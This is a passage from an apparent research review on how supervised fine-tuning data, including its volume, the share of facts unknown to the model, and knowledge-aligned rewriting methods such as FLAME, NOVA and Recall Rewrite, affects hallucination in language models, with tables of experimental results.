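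The advantage of RDS+ over random selection was greatest for small sets built for a single task. With 10,000 examples chosen separately for each of seven tasks, models averaged 50.5 with RDS+ and 41.1 with the better kind of random selection. With one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, the averages were 50.9 and 47.5. The larger RDS+ set was about 6% of the pool, but training on it gave practically the same result as training on the whole pool. When RDS+ selected more than a million examples, models did better than those trained on the full pool.

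The selection method's success depends heavily on the queries. Ivison and colleagues also selected 939,000 examples from the pool behind Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. With queries from the seven tasks, the model averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for the better of two random sets. With queries from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user prompts, the average fell to 67.3. Both random sets also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture, which scored 73.3 at the same size, although its developers designed it for more than these seven tasks.

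RDS+ can't check whether an answer is true. Changing a correct date in an example to a wrong one would barely change its hidden states, and so would barely change its chance of selection. None of the seven tasks measures hallucination in open-ended answers. On MMLU, the model trained on the 326,000-example RDS+ set scored 50.2, below the models trained on the two random sets. These experiments show that relevance to the task can matter more than volume, but they don't test the effect of having a subject expert remove false examples.

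### Data volume and factual accuracy

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of fine-tuning data affects answers to factual questions. They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on between 60 and many thousands of questions about places, with answers drawn from Wikipedia. They then asked the models new questions to answer from memory.

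Accuracy rose as the training set grew to 240 examples, then usually fell as more were added. When Llama 3 8B was trained on facts it had rarely got right beforehand, its accuracy was 8.9 percentage points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. Training on all the available examples gave some of the lowest scores. The paper's headline figure is a fall of up to 14%, but this appears to compare 1,920 examples of facts the base model rarely got right with 240 examples of facts it got right more often. The figure therefore combines the effect of volume with that of the base model's prior accuracy on the facts.

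Ye and colleagues also took the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most and restored their original values. They could undo up to 90% of the changes without reducing accuracy, and in some cases doing so raised accuracy by more than 10%. Much of the training had evidently not improved the models' ability to recall facts, and some of it had harmed that ability.

These results probably don't mean that 240 is the right size for an assistant's training set. All the examples were short questions of a few similar types, so a model could learn the format quickly and had little to gain from further examples. The larger sets also meant more training. Each model trained on its data once, in batches of eight, so 240 examples gave 30 updates and 1,920 examples gave 240 updates. Repeating the smaller set until the number of updates is equal would separate the effect of more examples from the effect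 of more training.

Becker and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for ordinary assistant data. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen 3 4B, separately on two datasets. The first contained 3,468 examples, each the opening question and answer of an English conversation from the crowd-written OASST1 collection. The second was the Tülu 3 mixture, which has 939,000 examples, about 270 times as many. They then measured factuality on 500 WildHallucinations topics and 500 biographies.

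| Measure | OASST1 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3,468 | about 939,000 |
| FActScore, WildHallucinations | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Supported claims, WildHallucinations | 8,059 | 6,452 |
| FActScore, biographies | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 5,061 | 2,689 |
| Average on four general tasks | 69.8 | 74.2 |

The model trained on the larger dataset had a FActScore 2.8 points higher on one test and 0.8 points lower on the other. Both models almost never refused, so how refusals are treated barely affects these figures. Becker and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two models. On biographies, about two thirds of each model's claims were unsupported.

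The model trained on Tülu 3 also gave shorter answers. The percentages of supported claims imply that it made about 16 checkable claims per biography, compared with 28 for the OASST1 model. It made fewer false claims in total, roughly 5,100 compared with 9,000, but only about half as many true ones. Claims early in an answer tend to be more accurate, so the model's small advantage on WildHallucinations might come partly from its shorter answers.

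The extra data did help with other things. Most of the rise in the general average came from IFEval, where the score went from 57.5 to 71.7. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Coding improved by 5.5 points, while school mathematics fell by 2.9. The two models were half a point apart on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. A developer who wanted a better assistant would have good reason to choose the larger set, even if it did little for hallucination.

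Results were similar with a second base model. Becker and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on OASST1 and compared it with the Olmo team's own SFT model, which was trained on the far larger Dolci dataset. OASST1 had slightly higher FActScores, with 75.8% against 75.6% on WildHallucinations and 35.2% against 34.7% on biographies. The gap was wider when all biography claims were counted together, with 37.3% supported for OASST1 and 30.7% for Dolci.

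Neither comparison isolates the effect of data volume. The datasets contain different questions, and their answers differ in length, style and the facts they require. The training settings may also have differed, since the paper reports them only for OASST1, on which the models trained for five epochs. Training on a random 3,468 examples from Tülu 3 would have kept the kind of content the same and shown what the other 935,000 examples contributed. Still, the results make it unlikely that adding more general instruction data alone would greatly reduce hallucination in models like these. In the same study, rewriting the OASST1 answers to fit the model's existing knowledge had a much larger effect on FActScore than switching to Tülu 3, although much of the gain on biographies came from refusals.

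The comparison also can't show whether expertise matters, because OASST1's contributors were a general crowd and Becker and colleagues did not have specialists select or correct the standard version. The near-tie between OASST1 and Tülu 3 is evidence that a small dataset can match a large one on factuality without expert curation.

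## Why training on facts a model does not know causes hallucination

Even a correct training example can make a model less accurate if the base model didn't learn the fact in pre-training. Experiments since 2024 have confirmed this effect, though its size depends on how long training lasts and how closely the new facts resemble those the model already learned. Rewriting training answers to fit what a model already knows may therefore help.

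### The argument from imitation

The AI researcher Leo Gao described the problem before ChatGPT existed, in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). Gao considers a model trained to imitate people's demonstrations, as in SFT, when the people know things that the model doesn't. In the Kelderby example, the model can't see the archive where the historian found the date, so its best imitation is to pick a plausible year and state it as plainly as the historian would.

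Gao expresses this with a standard identity:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here *x* is what the writer says and *h* is the information the writer had. Drawing *x* from this distribution is equivalent to guessing *h* and then treating the guess as an observation. A model that replied "I don't know" would have a higher training loss, because the historian never wrote that.

The argument depends on the gap between the writer's knowledge and the model's, so a careful specialist could do more harm than a crowd worker who writes only common knowledge. Conversely, a model that knows more than the writer learns to withhold what it knows, which Gao considered less dangerous. Gao expected reinforcement learning to help because an overconfident model earns less reward, but warned that models can exploit flaws in the reward.

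The conjecture that new facts in fine-tuning encourage hallucination spread after ChatGPT's release. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, asked why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk on reinforcement learning from human feedback that year. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites both as sources of the conjecture and tests it.

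### Four degrees of knowing a fact

For the test, Gekhman and colleagues had to determine which facts a base model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions generated from the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four other questions with their answers. For each prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question to sort the facts into four categories, a method they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

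| Category | Test | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all 10 greedy answers are right | who founded Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some greedy answers are right, but not all | the capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | no greedy answer is right, but at least one random answer is | Scott McGrew's occupation (journalist) | 17% |
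| Unknown | none of the 170 answers is right | where Benedict is located (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The method counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the reference. This is strict, but when the researchers read 100 answers marked wrong, 90 really were wrong. The Unknown category also proved reliable, since no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts.

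### Changing the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets with the same number of examples and mix of question types, but different shares of Unknown facts. They trained the model on each set for 50 epochs, or complete passes through the data, by which point it had learned every example. They also recorded its results with early stopping, which means stopping at the epoch with the best accuracy on separate development questions, usually between the fifth and the tenth.

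The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training. About a third of the questions were Unknown, which kept accuracy below 45% throughout. The model had not learned to abstain, so a fall in accuracy meant more wrong answers.

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose. To test whether this was only because the model had fewer useful examples to learn from, the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference, so the Unknown examples had neither helped nor hurt. After 50 epochs, however, the models trained with Unknown examples were clearly less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap widened as the share of Unknown facts rose.

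The difference comes from how quickly the model learns each kind of example. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts but only a small part of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as it learned the rest. Gekhman and colleagues fitted an equation to the results from every epoch and every training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

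Suppose half of the training set is known. If the model learns all of the known half and none of the Unknown half, the equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. If the model then learns the Unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls by 4.15 points to 36.4%. The measured accuracies for such a set were 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the equation predicts the size of the fall well. It accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

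Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at saying who founded a company. On seven such types, accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the types in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of answering without the knowledge to support its answers.

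They also trained the model on 6,142 examples from each category alone.

| Training facts | Accuracy with early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

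The best single category was MaybeKnown, the facts that the model sometimes recalls. Training on HighlyKnown facts instead gave nearly the same accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, but accuracy about 10 points lower on MaybeKnown ones. A developer who kept only the facts a model recalls every time would therefore remove some of the most useful examples. With early stopping, the natural mixture did as well as MaybeKnown facts alone, even though it included Unknown facts.

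The last column shows that after 50 epochs on Unknown facts, the model failed on 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. But few developers would train an assistant for that long on the same data, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on short questions. They note that early stopping may work less well for a mixture of tasks, since each task can have a different best stopping point.

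### When a whole kind of fact is new

Unknown facts can do serious harm much sooner than this if they make up all the training examples of one kind. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught a small Qwen model the facts for 2,000 of them by continuing its pre-training. They then fine-tuned it for three epochs on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and kept the other 1,000 for testing.

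When the researchers replaced all the training questions about one attribute, such as field of study, with questions about people the model had never encountered, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Replacing only some of the questions did less harm if the remaining known examples stayed in the training set. When the researchers removed those too, even a few unknown examples caused a large drop. Whether each kind of fact still included some known examples therefore predicted the damage better than the overall share of unknown facts did.

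Specialist data could easily have this problem. A set of answers about rare drug interactions might be a small part of a training mixture but consist almost entirely of facts that the model lacks. Dang and colleagues found that finishing training with examples the model already knew was a fairly easy remedy. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples into the rest of the data worked less well.

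### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with three open models. They trained each on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown facts. Without the Unknown facts in the training set, accuracy ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points relative to versions trained only on known facts.

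Kaplan and colleagues call this factual forgetting, meaning that a fine-tuned model gets wrong a question it answered correctly before. Models more easily forgot the facts they had recalled only some of the time. In the smallest model, accuracy on these facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

Their main remedy is self-distillation, in which a model learns new examples while staying close to an earlier copy of itself. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy as the "teacher". They then train on the full set with an added penalty:

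loss = ordinary SFT loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The "student" is the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, which works much as it does in reinforcement learning. The method doesn't need a list of the facts to protect, because it compares the two models only on the training examples. Held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, and the model learned 93% of the Unknown facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training. Penalties on changes to the model's parameters worked much less well, and the best of the alternatives tested reached only 83%.

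A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts can instead freeze some of its parameters. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and are thought to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of the smallest model, it learned the question format but just 1% of the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy stayed at 93%. Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training everything. The larger models still forgot facts unless the researchers trained only one component of the attention layers.

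Ordinary instruction data contains fewer and less explicit facts than these question sets. Kaplan and colleagues therefore trained the smallest model on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs and tested it on 229 factual questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval preference rate | Final factual accuracy | Change from the highest accuracy in any run | Change from the model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
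| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The 7.4-point drop makes the effect look larger than it is, because it is measured from the highest accuracy, 86.9%, which standard training reached after its third epoch. By the end, the model answered about 17 fewer of the 229 questions correctly than at that peak, but only about six fewer than the base model. Stopping after the third epoch would have avoided the loss, but the researchers chose the stopping point by preference rate, which led them to the fourth epoch, when factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%. The preference rates come from 200 prompts and vary by a point or two between runs, so the small advantage of self-distillation over standard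 training may be due to chance.

### Habit, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for why training on new facts causes hallucination, and more than one could be true. The behavioural explanation, which follows Gao's argument, is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the fact. The capacity explanation is that the model has limited room for facts, so new ones displace old ones. The interference explanation is that learning a fact also changes the model's stored knowledge about similar things.

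Kaplan and colleagues tested these with facts about imaginary places. Some places had names recombined from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country and trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts, all of which it learned. Learning a million facts about places with recombined names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

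They also replaced one or two parts of the name-like words with random characters, and measured how similar the base model's internal representations of all these names were to those of real cities. Similarity was 0.45 for random identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the partly random names, and 0.71 for the fully name-like ones. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, the model forgot more when the new names were more similar to real ones, with accuracy falling by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points respectively.

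A simplified mathematical model explains why similarity should matter. Suppose the network represents each subject by a list of numbers *k*, called a key, and each answer by another list *u*. One training step on a new subject *n* with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject *o* by

change = η · [uᵧ · (uₐ − ū)] · [kₙ · kₒ]

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last term measures how much the two keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the names have similar keys. A random identifier overlaps less, so it has less effect. The formula predicts only which names cause more forgetting. It doesn't explain why random identifiers cause so little, given that their similarity to real cities was still 0.45.

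These results strongly support interference and weaken the capacity explanation, at least for this model, which stored a million extra facts with little loss when the names in them were unusual. A model closer to its capacity limit might behave differently.

The evidence against the behavioural explanation is less complete. Both kinds of name required the model to give an answer it had not known, so a learned habit of answering without knowledge should have caused similar forgetting in both cases. But the test questions covered only facts the model had known before fine-tuning, whereas Gao's argument is about what a model does when it lacks the answer. Training on random identifiers could teach a model to name a country for every unfamiliar place without affecting its answers about Milan, and this test would not detect that. Interference is therefore the better explanation of forgetting,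 but the experiment provides little evidence about whether SFT also teaches models to guess.

Some of the guessing starts before SFT. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models began to learn facts about these people, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people they had never encountered. Fine-tuning on new people damaged the stored facts within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about those people. Mixing in the old biographies reduced the damage remaining at the end of fine-tuning but didn't prevent the early damage.

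Researchers disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that models attended less to the person's name in a question after learning unknown facts, and that limiting changes in the attention layers reduced the loss of accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues found stable attention patterns, and reproduced the main effects in a simple network with no attention layers. Kaplan's finding that training only the feed-forward layers causes just as much forgetting fits Zucchet's account better, although frozen attention layers can still behave differently when their inputs change.

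The wording of a question also affects how far the harm spreads. Dang and colleagues trained a model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, then tested it on variants. Performance fell by about 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This might help explain why the model in the 2024 experiment got worse at new types of question, since all the questions were short and similarly phrased.

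### Copying the pattern of an answer

Long answers give a model more opportunities to guess. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) describe what they call pattern copying, in which a model imitates the style or wording of its training answers even when it lacks the knowledge to do so accurately. When they trained Llama 2 on LIMA's long, detailed answers, the model often began a response correctly and then invented facts to lengthen it.

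To test this, they had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers by removing extra information, then trained the same model on the shortened answers. GPT-4 rated the new model's responses as more factual and helpful, though less detailed, and four human evaluators also found fewer hallucinations. This supports the behavioural explanation, because the shorter answers gave the model less detail to imitate. But shorter responses also contain fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers didn't report the share of claims that were correct. An expert's thorough answer might still be a poor training example for a model that knows only some of the facts in it.

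Models also copied wording from their training data into unrelated answers. When asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one model used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The evaluators examined 1,000 phrases they had marked as false or unhelpful, and matched 87% to training examples about similar concepts. They relied on their own judgment of resemblance and did not retrain the models without those examples, so the figure doesn't prove that the examples caused the errors. The copying occurred with every dataset in the study, including the human-written LIMA and Dolly, and Ghosh and colleagues report that it did not depend on the dataset's quality.

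The figure was only 14% for models trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA models trained on 1,000 examples were also rated more factual than fully fine-tuned models trained on 326,000. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA helped much less. Their LoRA models learned about 95% of the Unknown facts and ended with a held-out accuracy of 81% to 83%, compared with 78% for standard training. LoRA may therefore reduce hallucination mainly when it prevents the model from learning the new facts.

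## Rewriting training answers to fit what the model knows

If facts unknown to the model cause hallucination when they appear in training answers, developers can replace those answers with ones the model generated, delete the unknown claims, or drop whole examples. The result is called knowledge-aligned data. Most of these methods lower the share of false claims in a model's answers, but the largest reported gain comes mainly from the model declining about half of the requests.

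### More accurate answers, less accurate models

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began with a small test on biographies. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, then another set with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages placed before each request. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, continued training both copies with DPO, and tested them by having them write biographies of 183 other people from memory.

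| Model | Training data | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | none | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | none | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | answers from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | answers written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | answers from memory, the more accurate one preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
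| DPO | answers written with retrieval preferred to answers from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval made the model's answers 16 points more accurate, but SFT on those answers produced a model 2.2 points less accurate than SFT on answers from memory. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the DPO result is not. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answer contained details from Wikipedia that the model could not have produced alone, so training rewarded such details. The model then made about 48 claims per biography instead of 37, and fewer of them were correct.

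The test shows that more accurate training answers can produce a less accurate model. It can't show what fully correct answers would have done, because the retrieval answers had a FActScore of only 55.4%, meaning that nearly half of their claims lacked support.

### Training a model on its own answers

FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues built on this result, uses the model's own answers only where facts matter. It has two stages.

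For SFT, a language model first sorts the instructions by whether they call for factual knowledge. A request for a brief history of coffee counts as factual, unlike a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The model classified 1,013 of 3,200 instructions from the crowd-written OASST1 collection as factual. The other instructions keep their human answers. For each factual instruction, the method finds the five most similar instructions in the dataset, shows them to the base model with their human answers, and samples ten new answers to train on.

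Lin and colleagues tested this on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The base model scored 53.1% on biographies when they showed it five examples. Training on the human answers lowered the score to 44.7%, and training on FLAME's mixture lowered it to 49.5%. An AI judge chose the FLAME model over the one trained on human answers in 51.2% of comparisons.

The fall from 53.1% to 44.7% came partly from longer answers. The model trained on human answers made 21.1 correct claims per biography, up from the base model's 15.3, but its false claims nearly doubled, from 13.5 to 26.8. With FLAME's mixture, false claims dropped to 19.5, while correct claims dropped only to 19.9. On FAVA, a set of 141 knowledge questions from several sources, the FLAME model scored practically the same as the model trained on human answers.

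The second stage is DPO. In the standard version, the model writes four answers to each instruction and grades them for helpfulness, and the best and worst become a preference pair. This made the model trained on human answers write biographies that were about a fifth longer. Correct claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0, and the FActScore fell to 42.3%.

FLAME adds a second set of pairs for the factual instructions. A program splits each answer into claims, checks them against retrieved passages, and labels the answer with the largest share of correct claims as preferred over the one with the smallest. It discards a pair if the answers' helpfulness differs by more than half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. With both stages changed, the model scored 47.9%, with 25.9 correct and 28.5 false claims. It gave slightly more correct information and fewer false claims than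 the standard pipeline, a result that shorter answers or abstentions can't explain. When Lin and colleagues trained the standard SFT model on the factual pairs alone, it scored 47.1%, but the judge preferred it to the standard pipeline only 40.8% of the time.

### Deleting claims the model finds unlikely

A human answer often mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, and FLAME discards both. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's probabilities to find the doubtful claims within each answer.

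GPT-4o first splits the answer into claims. For each token in a claim, the method looks at the most probable alternatives that the base model might have written in its place. A second, smaller model judges whether each alternative would keep the meaning or contradict it. Then

token confidence = probability of alternatives that keep the meaning / probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it

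claim uncertainty = 1 − product of the token confidences

The historian wrote that Kelderby's library opened in 1911. If the base model gives 1911 a probability of 4% at that point and gives other years 36% in total, the confidence for that token is 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.1. If every other token has a confidence of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.9.

Wu and colleagues treat the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset as unfamiliar. This cut-off is relative, so it marks a quarter of the claims even in a dataset of common knowledge. In a specialist dataset where the model doesn't know half of the facts, the cut-off would leave many unknown facts in place.

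They tested two uses of these labels. In one, GPT-4o removes the uncertain claims from the answer. In the other, called UNIT, a list of the uncertain claims follows the unchanged answer, so that the model learns to warn users.

Removing claims the model was unsure of from the training answers reversed the effect of adding more data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers full of specialized detail. As they increased the training set from 10% of LFRQA to all of it, the share of true claims in the model's answers fell from 56.5% to 50.2% on biographies and from 82.2% to 73.8% on WildHallucinations. After they removed the uncertain claims, adding more data made the model more truthful.

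Removing those claims also made answers less helpful, according to a GPT-4o judge told to ignore correctness. Such a judge rewards detail even when it is false, so the loss would probably be smaller for users who care about accuracy.

The warnings were little better than guessing. Wu and colleagues scored them by averaging the share of false claims that the model listed and the share of true claims that it left off the list. Guessing would score 50%, and their models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. Even the best possible cut-off on the uncertainty values reached only about 62%. A model's confidence is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular claim is true, but it may still be good enough for choosing what to leave out of training.

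### Keeping only familiar examples

NOVA drops whole examples instead of editing them. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, sample ten answers to each instruction from the base model and compute two quantities. The first is the spread of the answers, measured on the model's internal representations of them. For the second, a small model groups the answers that mean the same thing and finds the group that best matches the training answer. The score is

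familiarity = share of the ten answers in the matching group / spread of the ten answers

If the base model never answers 1911 to the Kelderby question, no group matches and the example scores zero.

A low familiarity score can also mean that a question has many good answers. In the Alpaca dataset, the most familiar example was a request for the opposite of "assured", with the answer "Doubtful". The least familiar was a request for five songs for a summer party. Ranking by familiarity alone therefore favours short, easy examples.

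To correct for this, Si and colleagues add a second ranking, by quality. A reward model produces this ranking. It was trained on 3,751 Alpaca examples that language experts had revised for fluency, accuracy and coherence, and it learned to predict a score based on how much the experts had changed each example. NOVA averages the two ranks and keeps the best examples, for instance the top 5%, or about 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,002.

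The table shows results for Llama 3 8B trained on a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. MT-Bench is a set of 80 varied questions, and GPT-4 grades the model's answers, here out of 100.

| Training examples | FActScore, biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by three other selection methods | 46.7% to 47.2% | 65.0 to 66.2 |
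| Best 5% by familiarity and quality (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |
| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |

Training on less data probably accounts for part of NOVA's gain of 8.6 points. The three other methods, which don't look for familiar facts, gained about 5 points with subsets of the same size. All the models trained for three epochs, so those trained on 5% of the data had only a twentieth as many updates to learn unfamiliar facts. NOVA's gain did not come from abstention or brevity. The models in the main comparison answered every biography prompt, and the NOVA model made about 34 claims per answer, compared with 32 for the model trained on all the data.

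The quality ranking, which was based on the experts' edits, improved helpfulness rather than factuality. Selecting by this ranking alone raised FActScore by less than two points over using all the data. Adding it to the familiarity ranking lowered FActScore by five points but restored 16 points on MT-Bench. However, the experts specialized in language, and the reward model was trained on the extent of their edits, without labels showing which ones corrected facts. Subject specialists who removed false claims might have had a different effect.

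### Testing what the model can recall

Becker and colleagues put questions to the base model to find out what it knows. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has five steps:

1. GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
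4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers agrees with the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. It rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

A claim counts as known if it meets both of these conditions:

questions with at least one agreeing answer ≥ 2

questions with at least one contradicting answer ≤ 2

The test requires agreement on two questions in case one of them gives the answer away. It allows two contradictions because some questions are vague and have several right answers. The test resembles SliCK, but it applies to single claims within long answers.

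Becker and colleagues applied this to OASST1 with Qwen 3 4B as the base model. About 21% of the claims that needed stored knowledge counted as unknown. The method turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals and shortened the others from 18.5 claims to 16.5 on average.

Many of the deleted claims were true. One human-written answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore removed the correct figure, which a physicist checking the dataset would have kept.

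The method also misjudges what the model knows. For 19% of the deleted claims, none of the ten answers contradicted the claim, but too few clearly agreed with it. The rewriting step also replaced seven answers with refusals even though it had no claims to delete from them. One of these answers was the solution to a logic puzzle about pizza.

Like FLAME, a second method called Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own draft. The base model expands the draft, then GPT-4o mini checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported claims. The training answers therefore contain only claims that the model produced and Wikipedia supports.

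### A comparison on the same data

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on five versions of the OASST1 answers and asked each resulting model to write 500 biographies. They used the version of UNIT that deletes claims and only the SFT stage of FLAME. The last column and the scores without refusals are calculated from their published figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | FActScore, refusals counted as fully supported | FActScore without refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
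|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 34.1% | 33.6% | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 33.4% | 32.6% | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
| UNIT, claims deleted | 3 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 39.9% | 39.2% | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 76.4% | 52.4% | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

FLAME did not help here. Its training answers come unchecked from the base model, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more errors than the 70-billion-parameter one Lin and colleagues used. Checking the drafts against Wikipedia, as Evidence Rewrite does, raised the score by more than six points. Training answers apparently need to be correct as well as familiar, though some of the gain may come from removing guesses, which were not based on anything the model had learned.

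Recall Rewrite has by far the highest score, but without its refusals the average is only

(500 × 76.4 − 252 × 100) / 248 = 52.4%

Even this comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 248 people the Recall Rewrite model wrote about were easier than the ones it refused to write about. Becker and colleagues also compared the two models on those same 248 people. The standard model made 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, and the Recall Rewrite model made 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from 48.5% to 56.3%.

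Across all the biographies, the share of true claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. Roughly 60% of that gain came from declining the harder requests, and the rest came from more accurate answers.

Most of the refusals were well placed. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer whom the standard model described as a Swedish singer. Only one refusal, about the Brazilian president Lula, replaced a biography that was at least 70% correct. On WildHallucinations, which covers better-known people and things, the Recall Rewrite model scored 84.1% (82.1% without its 55 refusals) and the standard model scored 74.4%. Eight of those refusals replaced answers that were mostly right, including the standard model's answer about the blood thinner Lovenox, in which all 21 claims were correct.

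A user who wants information might do better with UNIT. On biographies, the UNIT model made almost as many supported claims as the standard model and a third fewer unsupported ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more false claims, but it also removed half of the true ones.

### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods in this comparison differ in more than the facts they keep, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They trained Qwen 3 4B on the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals each time. They changed only which claims they left in the ordinary answers, so that the base model knew all, half or none of the claims that required knowledge.

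| Known share in training answers | Refusals, biographies | FActScore without refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Refusals, WildHallucinations | FActScore without refusals, WildHallucinations |
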